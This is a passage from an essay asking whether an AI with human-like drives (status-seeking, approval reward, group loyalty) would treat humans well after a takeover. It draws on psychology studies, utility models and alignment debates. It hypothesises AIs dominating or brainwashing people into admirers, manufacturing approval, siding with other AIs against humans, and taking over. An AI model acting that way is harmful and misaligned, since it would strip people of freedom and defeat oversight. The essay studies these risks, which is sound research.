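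An AI might also seek rank only among other AIs, with no wish to rule humans and no interest in their opinion. The effect on humans would then depend on what the AIs competed over. A contest over elegant proofs might leave people undisturbed, but a contest over who had the most computing power, territory or energy could use up what people needed to live. It would have no natural stopping point, because a lead lasts only until a rival catches up. People already spend heavily to signal wealth. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on visible leisure goods such as watches and radios.

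If AIs sought status only from one another, the outcome for humans could be anything from comfortable neglect to extinction, and human wishes would not affect it unless AIs happened to admire one another for looking after people. An AI that wanted to dominate humans would need some of them alive, so it might be less likely to kill everyone than one that sought status only from other AIs, even though its motive is crueller.

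### Morality as a status game

Morality keeps many ambitious people in check, but it may not do the same for a status-seeking AI. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, gave a reason to worry about this in his 2021 essay *Morality is Scary*. He thinks many alignment researchers picture morality as something people know they might be wrong about and are eager to improve by careful thought. In his view, this describes moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but few other people.

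For most people, Dai prefers the account in Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, in which people display virtue and their community gives them status in return. Evolution supplied only a few instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour one's own group. These are vague enough to support very different moral codes, and each code feels like fact to those who live by it. Storr points out that Marie Stopes, whom many people honour as a pioneer of birth control, was also an antisemite and a eugenicist. He also says that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a woman who gives her brother a kidney can hardly do so anonymously.

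The findings on status give Dai's view somewhat better support. People give more to charity when others can see them, and buy more environmentally friendly products in a shop than when shopping privately online. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the desire for status might motivate people more to look generous than to be generous. If Dai is right, the moral language in human writing partly reflects what earned praise in various places. A system that learned from it could speak movingly about justice and still change its position when the praise came from a different audience. Dai wrote that part of him feared many futures in which people had "solved" alignment more than one in which a paperclip maximiser simply wiped out biological life.

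A reader replied that nearly everyone's morality works this way, including philosophers', and that their tribe just awards status for different things. Dai agreed and added that AI might disrupt the philosophers' game too, for instance if everyone began using AI advisers to play it. If the reader is right, the original worry applies to philosophers as well.

The same reader made a better point, that people have real values beneath the status game. Most people care somewhat about the happiness of others, though far more about some than about others. An AI could serve those values instead of the moral display, perhaps by giving each person a private utopia. Dai replied that such concern had not prevented people from committing atrocities in the name of morality. He also doubted that people who live for status would be content alone, and wondered whether they would fill their utopias with simulated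 inferiors to dominate. The reader would have banned copying real people without their consent, but accepted that someone might create new people for this purpose. Asked to describe a personal utopia, the reader included high status for its owner, to whatever extent not everyone could have it. Rank is still relative in a private utopia, so giving its owner high status requires someone else there to rank lower.

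Another participant expected people to improve their values over time with the help of an aligned AI, provided they remained free to change their minds. Dai wondered what would happen if people asked the AI to make them more moral, but by this meant giving them fewer doubts about what they already believed.

It is unclear how much of morality is a status game, but a norm that starts as a way of winning praise can still protect people. Storr thinks the game is useful because it gives billionaires a reason to pay for libraries. Customers are also protected when a man doesn't cheat them only because his neighbours would despise him for it. He becomes dangerous if he moves somewhere that admires a clever swindle, or if he stops caring what his neighbours think.

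### Approval reward

Byrnes explains the origin of status-seeking differently, and his account also explains a good deal of ordinary decency. He thinks social status is too abstract to be an innate goal. In his view, the brain learns its concepts from experience and stores them without labels. Genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will come to mean "these people look up to me", so they can't attach a reward to that pattern. They can only attach rewards to something cruder that the brain can detect.

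His candidate is a drive he calls approval reward, which he describes in *Social drives 2* (2025). It feels good when someone you like or admire seems pleased with you, and bad when they seem displeased. This makes you want prestige, because people who admire you are pleased to see you, and it makes you want to help, because people are pleased with someone who has just helped them. It also leads people to follow the norms of those they admire and criticise others who break them. The drive has bad effects too, since people compete for credit, soften bad news and pretend not to notice problems for which others might blame them.

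According to Byrnes, merely imagining approval also brings the reward. Imagined approval is less rewarding than real approval but always available, and he guesses that some people turn their attention to it as many as 10,000 times a day. He thinks pride often consists of this. A woman who finds a wallet on an empty street may return it because she likes how she would look to her friends if they could see her. Pride can even conflict with the pursuit of status, as when somebody defends a principle although everyone around them will scorn them for it and a pure status-seeker would keep quiet.

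Byrnes thinks the wish to frighten people comes from a drive unrelated to approval reward. In the comments on one of his later essays, he suggested that a certain kind of sociopath has very little approval reward, and so little interest in prestige, but may still have a strong wish to dominate. If so, an AI could inherit approval reward, the better of the two drives, without the wish to dominate, or the reverse.

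The theory is speculative. Byrnes says that part of it relies on groups of brain cells that, as far as he knows, no one has yet discovered. One reader objected that approval could explain why people keep punishing norm-breakers, but not how the custom began. Byrnes replied that punishment might start as ordinary anger at someone who gets in your way, and that others would then learn to read such anger as a sign of what you value. Researchers also disagree more broadly about how much of this is inborn. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the idea that humans genetically inherit mental machinery specialised for norms, and argues for a cultural explanation. Approval reward is not specialised for norms, so she and Byrnes could both be partly right.

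Whether an AI would have anything like approval reward depends on how developers build it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes writes that language models show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people, because they imitate people. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down in more capable models, and Byrnes is unsure whether they are right. He expects the most powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning agents of another kind. These would have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

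### When an agent can manufacture its own approval

Suppose an AI did have this drive and became far more powerful than the people whose approval it wanted. It could earn their approval by treating them well, but it could also change them so that they approved of it anyway. Byrnes accepts that an AI that wanted humans to admire it, and had nothing else to hold it back, would brainwash them into adoring fans. It might then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human ever has. These people would be alive and apparently delighted, but they would not be free.

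People have milder ways to gain approval and avoid disapproval. Powerful people surround themselves with flatterers, Byrnes says, partly because they can choose their company and partly because people want to please them. He considers himself frank and independent-minded, but has noticed a strong pull toward pleasing the few famous people he has met. Anyone can also avoid feeling hurt by disapproval by ignoring the critic, or by deciding that the critic is an enemy or doesn't matter. A powerful AI could do all of this, and it could also run a million copies of a program that admired it.

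Rewarding an AI for good behaviour doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting its owner to notice it following the rules, but to take no pride in following them. He also thinks a system learns to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest it seems.

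The case for optimism is that the audience people want to impress can be imaginary. Some people try to live up to a religious figure or even a cartoon character, and no amount of power would let them brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes also concludes that his own dislike of lying mostly protects his idea of himself as an honest person, rather than coming from a simple fear of exposure. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, and he feels this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie much. Yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is sure is correct. An AI with that kind of pride would gain nothing by manipulating people into admiring it, because its pride would not depend on their opinion.

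However, people who lose contact with others or hold unchecked power over them sometimes go badly wrong. This suggests that pride may need occasional reinforcement from real people who might catch you out. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One example is weak evidence, especially since Lee's power had limits. After long indecision, Byrnes decided that some motives of this sort could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's designers set things up in the right way.

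Even if an AI's pride survives, what it takes pride in may change. Most theories of goal-directed agents predict that an agent will try to keep its present goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still wants them. Byrnes thinks people are more relaxed about their goals changing because they mostly endorse desires that their friends and idols would admire. Approval reward would therefore do little to stop an AI's values from drifting, and could steer them toward whatever its chosen companions respected. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Similarly, an AI that had learned how to behave from humans might come to find other AIs far more impressive, and would then take its idea of good behaviour from them.

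## Group loyalty and indifference to outsiders

An AI that took its standards from other AIs might also come to see them as its own group and humans as outsiders. People often treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, but their motives for doing so vary widely.

A father who buys a coat for his daughter but not for the girl next door is favouring his own. He wishes the girl no harm and would lend her a coat if she were shivering. A football fan who cheers when a rival supporter falls down the steps is hostile. A motorist who kills a few hundred insects on a drive is indifferent. He has nothing against insects, but he wouldn't slow down to spare them.

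Suppose an agent gives the welfare of its own group a weight of 1 and the welfare of outsiders a weight of *w*. It favours its own group if *w* is between 0 and 1, is indifferent to outsiders if *w* is 0, and is hostile to them if *w* is below 0. Among people of similar strength, hostility is usually the main danger, because an indifferent neighbour mostly leaves you alone. But a far stronger agent can do terrible harm without hostility, as the hypothetical paperclip maximiser would.

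### How much people favour their own group

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues published experiments on how little it takes to make people favour a group. The researchers told schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, that their groups were based on how they guessed the number of dots on a screen or, in a second experiment, on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each divided money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could never award any to himself. Most boys still gave more to the one from their own group.

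The boys chose between fixed pairs of payments, measured in points. In one set, the options ranged from 19 for the boy in their own group and 25 for the boy in the other group to 7 for their own and 1 for the other, with 13 each in the middle. Someone who only wanted his own group to do well would choose 19 and 25. The boys tended to accept fewer points for their own group in order to put it ahead of the other, so even a meaningless label produced some of the rivalry over rank that people show elsewhere.

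A later meta-analysis, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, found a fairly modest bias overall. It combined studies in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group. At that size, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if groups made no difference. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also concluded that the gap came from people favouring insiders rather than from a wish to hurt outsiders.

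The gap was larger when people depended on one another. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's result depends on what the others do, and only 0.19 in games without such dependence. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how to split some money and the other has to accept. An all-powerful AI would be in much the same position as the dictator, so the weaker favouritism in these games is somewhat encouraging. But the players were dividing small sums in a study, and they still lived in a society that expects people to be fair.

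People may favour their own group because they care more about insiders, or just because they expect insiders to treat them better in return. The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* considers both explanations and finds it unclear how much each contributes. If expectations are the main cause, an AI that needed nothing from anyone might have less reason to favour any group. It would also have less reason to be kind to outsiders, since people are often kind to strangers partly because they hope for something back.

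Reputation has a similar effect. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that concern for reputation made people more cooperative with both insiders and outsiders in every society studied. An AI would lose this motive if it stopped caring what humans thought of it, or if human opinion could no longer affect it.

### How far moral concern reaches

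The outsiders in these games were other people. To see how concern declines beyond people, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked participants to place 30 kinds of being and natural object in circles of moral concern. An item scores 3 in the inner circle, where the participant accepts a duty to protect its welfare. It scores 2 in the outer circle, for moderate concern, 1 in the fringes, for minimal concern without obligation, and 0 outside the circles. The items come in groups of three, so a group can score at most 9.

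The first study used 117 Americans whom the researchers recruited online. These were some of the average scores:

| Group | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Family member, partner, close friend | 8.90 |
| Fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 |
| Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
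| Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

Participants agreed almost completely about their families, but about little else. Total scores could range from 0 to 90, and the highest and lowest scorers were 67 points apart. Age, sex, religion and politics were not significantly related to the total. An AI with human-like concern for others might therefore care about nearly everything or only about a few close friends.

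The scores were also somewhat related to what people said they would give up. In another study, 289 participants imagined a dictator who would destroy some group, such as Africans, prisoners or chimpanzees, unless a volunteer died in its place. Those with wider circles said they were more willing to die, though the correlation was only 0.25 and the questionnaire required no actual sacrifice. In the final study, participants could join a real letter-writing campaign for animals' legal rights, and each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of joining. This is weak evidence, because the lower end of the confidence interval was no effect.

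### How people treat animals

The treatment of animals is the clearest test of how humans behave toward outsiders who can't resist them. People kill tens of billions of farmed land animals a year, mostly chickens, after keeping many of them in crowded sheds. Hardly anyone does this out of hatred. A man who would be upset to see someone kick a hen may still buy the cheapest chicken in the shop, because the price affects him much more than the chicken's life does.

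His concern is not exactly zero, either. In Crimston and colleagues' study, chickens, fish and bees averaged just under 1 point, close to the score for minimal concern. Minimal concern evidently does not prevent factory farming. Chickens are also among the most numerous birds on Earth, so the species has survived very well. If humans ended up in a similar position, the outcome would meet the survival grade of human compatibility but not the freedom grade.

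The comparison with farm animals isn't exact, because people farm animals for food and an AI would have no need to eat humans. Wild animals that lose their habitat to a new motorway may be a closer parallel. Unlike animals, humans can also object, propose a deal or explain what hurts in words that a language model would understand. That should help, although conquerors have often taken land from people whose objections they understood.

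In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI might protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. They mainly doubt that it would have such a human motive, but add that the motive is patchy even in people, whose other tastes affect which animals they protect. Cute pandas have many more defenders than the giant earwig. People would happily get rid of malarial mosquitoes, and might alter parasites whose young eat their way out of living hosts. An AI with the same attitude might keep humans but remove whatever it found distasteful. Yudkowsky and Soares give music and loneliness as possible examples.

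### The widening of moral concern

The history of moral concern is more hopeful. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues note in *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* that modern people extend moral concern to humans and animals whom their ancestors would never have considered. In a 2016 paper, Crimston and colleagues mention that Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes basic rights such as freedom from torture. In 2012, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. If a human-like AI's values drifted the same way, it might come to care about more beings, including us.

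Whether this should reassure anyone depends on why concern has widened. Some outsiders won better treatment by becoming harder to ignore, as workers did by striking, and humans could not count on doing the same against a superhuman AI. But power can't be the whole explanation. In the 1790s many British families gave up sugar from slave plantations, although enslaved people in the Caribbean had no way to reward them for it. Concern has also widened to great apes, which can't vote. People seem able to extend their sympathy when they are comfortable enough, and an AI that had taken over would be more comfortable than anybody in history.

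On the other hand, factory farming grew as people became more concerned about animals. Sympathy has spread fastest where people had to give up little to act on it.

### Whom a human-like AI would count as its own

We have assumed so far that humans would be the outsiders. But a human-like AI might see humanity as its own group, and its loyalty would then benefit us.

An AI might come to see itself as part of the human group, since language models learned their languages, jokes and history from people. A reader has far more in common with a model that can discuss a Victorian novel with her than with a dolphin. Marks and colleagues reported that a model may even write of human ancestors as its own. Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys also suggest that group membership needs very little basis, so if developers consistently treated an AI as one of us, it might readily accept that.

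The same flexibility means that an AI could just as easily side with other AIs. They would have in common that humans can retrain, copy or retire any of them. Many might be copies of one model, and would find one another easier to understand and predict than any human. As AIs took over more work, they would also depend more on one another and less on people, and the experiments on cooperation suggest that favouritism is strongest when members of a group depend on one another. People also often describe "humans" and "AIs" as separate sides, so a model trained on their writing would learn that division.

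Loyalty can also be indexical, meaning that its object depends on who holds it, as with Anna's concern for her own family. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) found favouritism in text from nearly all the base models tested, but the "we" in a sentence that begins "We are" can refer to any group. A model could learn how loyal people behave without becoming loyal to humans.

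An AI might also define its in-group by something other than whether its members are humans or AIs. It could favor its own company, its users or the speakers of a particular language, with humans and AIs both inside and outside the group. Most people would still be outsiders, and having a few humans in the group would not make them any safer.

### Do language models already prefer other AIs?

One experiment seems to bear directly on this. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a human and one by a language model. They modelled the design on studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under, say, Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Their version had no names, so the models could tell the source of each description only from its writing style.

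The team used 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a plain list of features, and a model then wrote a new advertisement from the list. For the papers, a model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length as the original. For the films, a model wrote a summary from only the title and year. Other models were then given pairs of human and model-written texts and had to recommend one product, paper or film from each pair. The models making the choices included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

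A preference for the AI's text might just mean that the AI had written better text. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked human research assistants to make similar choices without knowing who had written what. They counted a result as bias only if the models chose the AI's version more often than the humans did. With text by GPT-4, the results were:

| Item | Humans who chose the AI's version | Models that chose the AI's version |
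|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the text, models still favoured AI-written product descriptions 66 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for humans. For films, the rates were nearly equal, at 56 per cent for models and 57 per cent for humans.

Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 chose the first product about 73 per cent of the time. The team showed every pair in both orders, but a strong bias toward the first text can still hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of its author, and in the remaining cases chooses the AI's text 90 per cent of the time. Half of the first texts are by an AI, so the measured preference would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, or 58 per cent instead of 90.

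Laurito and colleagues argue convincingly that models sometimes choose AI-written text for reasons humans don't share. However, they call their human comparison preliminary, since it used only 13 human assistants, with six for each type of item. They also can't tell whether the models were responding to AI style itself or to signs of social background in the human texts. Language models have well-known biases against some groups, and AI prose may lack the features that trigger them.

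The study doesn't show that the models were loyal to other AIs. A loyal agent wants its group to do well, but these models were only recommending a rucksack or a film. Nobody told them which text came from an AI, and the researchers didn't test whether they could tell. A person can prefer books in plain English without being loyal to the people who write them. To test for loyalty, researchers would have to see whether a model would help another AI even when that meant giving up something it would otherwise choose, and whether it did so because the other was an AI.

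*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), a later study in which models judged résumés, makes solidarity look less likely as an explanation. According to the version of its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. The bias against human résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across major models. Solidarity with AIs in general would not obviously lead a model to rate another AI's work below its own. A preference for its own familiar style is a simpler explanation.

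A bias can hurt people even if it has no motive behind it. Laurito and colleagues describe a "gate tax", in which job-seekers must pay for AI help with their applications because an AI will read them. If AI agents later did business for themselves, the same bias could lead them to deal mostly with one another, and humans could lose influence even if no AI intended it.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

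Even if a human-like AI saw us as outsiders, it might still care about us slightly. An AI with the resources of a solar system might have to give up only a very small share of them to leave humans a comfortable planet. Researchers have therefore argued at length about whether slight concern would save us.

Soares began one such exchange by arguing that concern for all kinds of minds does not come automatically with intelligence. In his parable, human explorers meet the drones of an ant queen who would gladly kill them for their resources. When the humans ask whether conscious beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is a human peculiarity. Soares thinks a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in strange ways would be wonderful, but he doesn't expect an AI to want that future unless people work out how to make it do so.

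Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that an AI wouldn't acquire such values automatically, but he disputed that it would care so little that it would kill everyone for their atoms. He pointed out that humans care at least a little about what weak creatures want. They kill cows when they gain something by it, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents existed. Since the one intelligent species we know has this trait, he thinks anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would lack it needs a strong argument.

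Soares and Yudkowsky attribute human kindness to many accidents of our history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that having many separate causes makes kindness look like less of a fluke, since other minds would have their own causes. Language models, for instance, learn by imitating people who are known to be kind. But he was impressed by the opposing argument that evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become cleverer. If kindness were a real handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

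He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, mentioning rapid industrialisation and conflict as causes, and believes people should work hard to avoid a takeover. He was also setting aside spite and any other strong preference that conflicts with human survival. The evidence on rivalry suggests that a human-like AI might well have such preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that the AI wouldn't be human-like, so assuming that it is removes much of this disagreement. Their second objection, that a small concern for humans might not do humans much good, remains. It helps to separate how much an AI cares from what exactly it cares about.

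### How a small weight turns into a large or empty share

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources to divide between its own group and humans, and it gives 90 per cent weight to its group's interests and 10 per cent to those of humans. Whether humans get anything depends on how quickly additional resources satisfy each side's interests.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of resources is worth the same, so the first few units matter enormously and later ones matter less and less. The AI then chooses *x* to make

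0.9 ln(1000 − *x*) + 0.1 ln *x*

as large as possible. Giving humans slightly more gains it 0.1/*x* per unit and costs it 0.9/(1000 − *x*). The two are equal when *x* is 100, so a 10 per cent weight earns humans exactly 10 per cent of the resources. By the same calculation, a weight of one millionth would earn them a millionth.

With linear utility, every unit is worth as much as the last. The total is now

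0.9(1000 − *x*) + 0.1*x* = 900 − 0.8*x*.

This falls with every unit that humans receive, so the AI gives them nothing. It would do the same if their weight were 49 per cent. The AI does care about humans in this case, but it always prefers to use the next unit for something else.

The two sides need not have the same kind of utility, and the mixed cases are more extreme:

| Own group's utility | Humans' utility | Units for humans, out of 1,000 |
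|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 100 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 991 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | About 0.11 |

In the third row, the AI's own group has had enough after 9 units, and humans get everything else. In the fourth, the AI always wants more for its group, so humans get a ninth of a unit however rich the AI becomes. The size of a unit affects the exact figures in these two rows but not the pattern.

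The human desire for comfort is satisfied fairly soon, which is one reason very rich people can give so much away. Competition for rank and the ambition to fill the galaxy with one's descendants have no such limit. An AI with motives that can be satisfied might be generous to us even if it gave our welfare only a tiny weight, while one with limitless motives might give us nothing even if that weight were fairly large.

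If an AI's utility is logarithmic in resources, even a minute weight on human welfare could leave people enough to live on. A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice all the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the AI would start out on Earth, without the resources of the rest of the solar system. For a while, sparing the planet could require it to give up much more than a billionth of what it had, and people would have to survive that period to receive their share.

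### Why the content of the concern matters as much as its weight

Even if humans do get their 100 units, the AI still has to decide how to use them, and it will use them for whatever it happens to value about humans.

Suppose the AI values the number of contented human lives. Supporting a million free people takes 2 units, because they need room to disagree, move about and make mistakes. Supporting a million people whose moods and movements it controls takes only 1 unit. With 100 units, it could support 50 million free people or 100 million controlled ones, so it chooses to control them. Doubling its concern for humans to 20 per cent would produce 200 million controlled people and still no free ones. Suppose another AI gives humans only 1 per cent weight, but counts only lives that people have chosen for themselves. With 10 units, it supports 5 million free people.

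In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has all our values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might eventually give us a good life once it had satisfied its other wants, but the second might never do so, however many resources it had to spare. They expect a small concern for humans to mix with the AI's other preferences and become distorted, much as people's love of nature comes out as a love of pandas.

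They also list ways in which an AI might act on a wish for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish that fits within a budget, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might keep enforcing the values of the 2020s for thousands of years after people had outgrown them. Or it might decide that all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and think reality would be stranger.

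In his exchange with Christiano, Soares doubted that even humans would pass this test. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would teach them about friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. Christiano thought most people would be more sensible and would ask the aliens, learn that the aliens hated the plan, and try something else. He argued that helping others usually includes some respect for their independence, and that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that we don't want to die.

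Soares replied that the trouble might come more gradually. People's wishes aren't very consistent, so they might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. The discussion made him a little more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and warp them, although he still thought death was more likely.

Christiano's point is stronger for an AI with human-like drives than for an alien one, since asking people what they want is an ordinary part of human kindness. But people haven't always asked. In Canada, officials and churches took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools, where staff punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Some of those responsible sincerely believed they were helping, even though many parents told them they weren't.

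## Ordinary human motives combined with unchecked power

The parents of those Canadian children objected, but they had no way to penalize officials for ignoring them. Human decency may depend a good deal on whether the people affected can retaliate, refuse to cooperate or go to court. The argument against the hope that human-like goals would make an AI safe assumes that this is at least partly true, and that a superhuman AI would have no such response from us to fear. Philosophers made similar claims long before anyone worried about AI, and psychologists have since tested parts of them by giving people small amounts of power over others.

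### Hume and Hobbes on those who cannot hit back

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for mistreating it. Hume thought humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. Our compassion would be the only restraint on how we treated them, and they would keep their food and shelter only as long as we let them.

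Hume reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who live under them. A farmer leaves his neighbour's apples alone, the neighbour leaves the farmer's hens alone, and both are better off. If the neighbour could never take a hen, the farmer would gain nothing from the bargain. *Hume on Resentment* (*Hume Studies*, 1980) reads this passage as adding a new condition for justice. Hume had already argued that justice needs moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, and he now added that it needs a society of rough equals who can make each other feel the effects of their resentment.

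Hume thought that people had unchecked power over animals, and that Europeans had imagined they had the same power over Native Americans and had then abandoned compassion as well as justice in treating them. This is a bad sign for anyone hoping to rely on an AI's compassion, because compassion is the one restraint Hume expected to survive when power is unchecked.

One can object that Hume's account of justice is too narrow, because people do respect the rights of those who can't hit back. A baby can inherit a house, and nobody thinks it fair to steal it because the baby is helpless. But a thief would have to deal with the baby's relatives and the police, so the example doesn't show what would happen if every adult were as helpless as the baby.

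A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that no human is strong enough to be safe from the rest, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, through a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Hobbes expected this equality to make people fight when they have no government, since everyone has some hope of winning and a reason to strike first. They escape by giving up some of their freedom on condition that others do the same. Someone who was already safe from everyone would therefore have much less reason to accept those terms.

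### Why rulers behave badly

History has had many cruel rulers, and the possible explanations for their cruelty have different implications for AI. Suppose a mayor starts taking bribes. Perhaps the office changed him, and after a few years of deference he felt he deserved more than his salary. Perhaps he would always have taken a bribe, but nobody offered him one when he was a bus driver. Or perhaps he ran for mayor in order to take bribes.

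Research on power supports more than one of these explanations. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) concludes that power can profoundly change people and that it also frees them to express what they are already like. The effects of power may therefore depend on who holds it.

The third explanation is that unusual people seek power, which can lead to many bad rulers even if power changes nobody's character. In a country of 1,000 adults, suppose 50 are ruthless. If one in five of the ruthless people and about one in a hundred of the others get into high office, each group will supply about 10 officials. About half the officials will then be ruthless, compared with 5 per cent of the population.

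If this explains most of the trouble, an AI that resembled a typical person might be a fairly mild ruler. If power mainly reveals what people are already like, the AI would act on whatever typical people want but can't get away with. If power changes people, and the AI inherited the part of human psychology that causes the change, it might lose its values even if they were excellent at the start.

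### What people give to someone who has to accept

The dictator game comes close to Hume's case, because one player divides the money and the other has to accept the split and can't retaliate. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis combined more than a hundred such experiments. The dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. A little over a third of them gave nothing, but the rest gave something to a stranger who could do nothing for or against them. This supports Hume's belief that compassion would remain when justice had gone, and it is about the best evidence from this kind of research for the hope.

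The average depends heavily on the rules, however. In some versions of the game, the dictator can take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel reported that this option had no statistically significant effect. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of replications, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's work in 2014 and found it robust except on this point, where they found an effect that was significant and large enough to matter. When taking is possible, people are less generous, and some who would otherwise have given a little take instead. An AI after a takeover would be in the position of a dictator who can take, since people would already be using the farmland and power stations it might want.

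The source of the money also matters. In one experiment, the dictators earned their money by answering quiz questions, and the procedure hid their choices even from the experimenters. More than nine in ten kept everything. An AI that had designed and built its own factories might similarly feel that their output belonged to it. But it isn't cruel to keep quiz winnings from a student in the next room, and the same person might well share them if the student were starving.

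Most players in these games have been students dividing small sums, and both players return to their ordinary lives afterwards. The games have not tested how people would act if they controlled a whole planet.

### Experiments that hand out power

Researchers who want to find out what power itself does need to give it to people who didn't ask for it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), did this with students at a Swiss business school. In their first study they picked 162 leaders at random from 478 participants and let each leader choose how to pay everyone in the group, with real money. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who led whom.

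A leader with one follower started from a default of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by cutting the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost the follower 180. Others had three followers instead of one. In every version, the leader gained 5 points for every 6 that the followers lost between them, so taking more always left the group poorer. The researchers counted either of the selfish options as antisocial, and estimated how likely leaders were to choose one:

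| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders in the strongest position were twice as likely to make an antisocial choice as those in the weakest. Leaders were chosen at random, so the increase can't be due to greedy people seeking the job. Even with the least power, nearly four in ten leaders were willing to shrink the total and take from their follower.

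In the second study, Bendahan and colleagues asked everyone what a responsible leader ought to do. Only about 3 per cent chose the antisocial option, and the researchers told all the participants this result before the game began. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third, those 72 also got the very selfish option.

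Among leaders who had earlier said that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option, 44 of 94 in the low-power group never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of 67 in the high-power group. The leaders who gained power also became more selfish as it grew. Their estimated chance of choosing selfishly all five times in a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then to 39, while it stayed at about 14 per cent for leaders whose power did not change.

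Bendahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that breaking a social norm has a psychological cost, which shrinks as power grows. In a simplified form, a leader who takes *x* points more than the norm allows gets a benefit of

*x* − *c*(*p*)*x*,

where *p* is the leader's power and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort caused by each extra point. If *c* is above 1, the leader stops at the norm. If power pushes *c* below 1, the leader takes as much as possible. On this account power changes people, because the same act troubles them less than it used to.

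The results also fit two simpler explanations, neither of which requires the leader's character to change. The fourth option offered three times as large a gain, so some leaders may have been willing all along to act selfishly for that much, but not for the smaller gain. Extra followers also spread the harm. With a single follower in the second study, the selfish choice cut that person's pay from 70 points to 10. With three followers, it cut each one's pay only from 70 to 50, and a leader might find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. Both explanations would also apply to an AI, which could gain far more than 150 points and could spread the harm over eight billion people.

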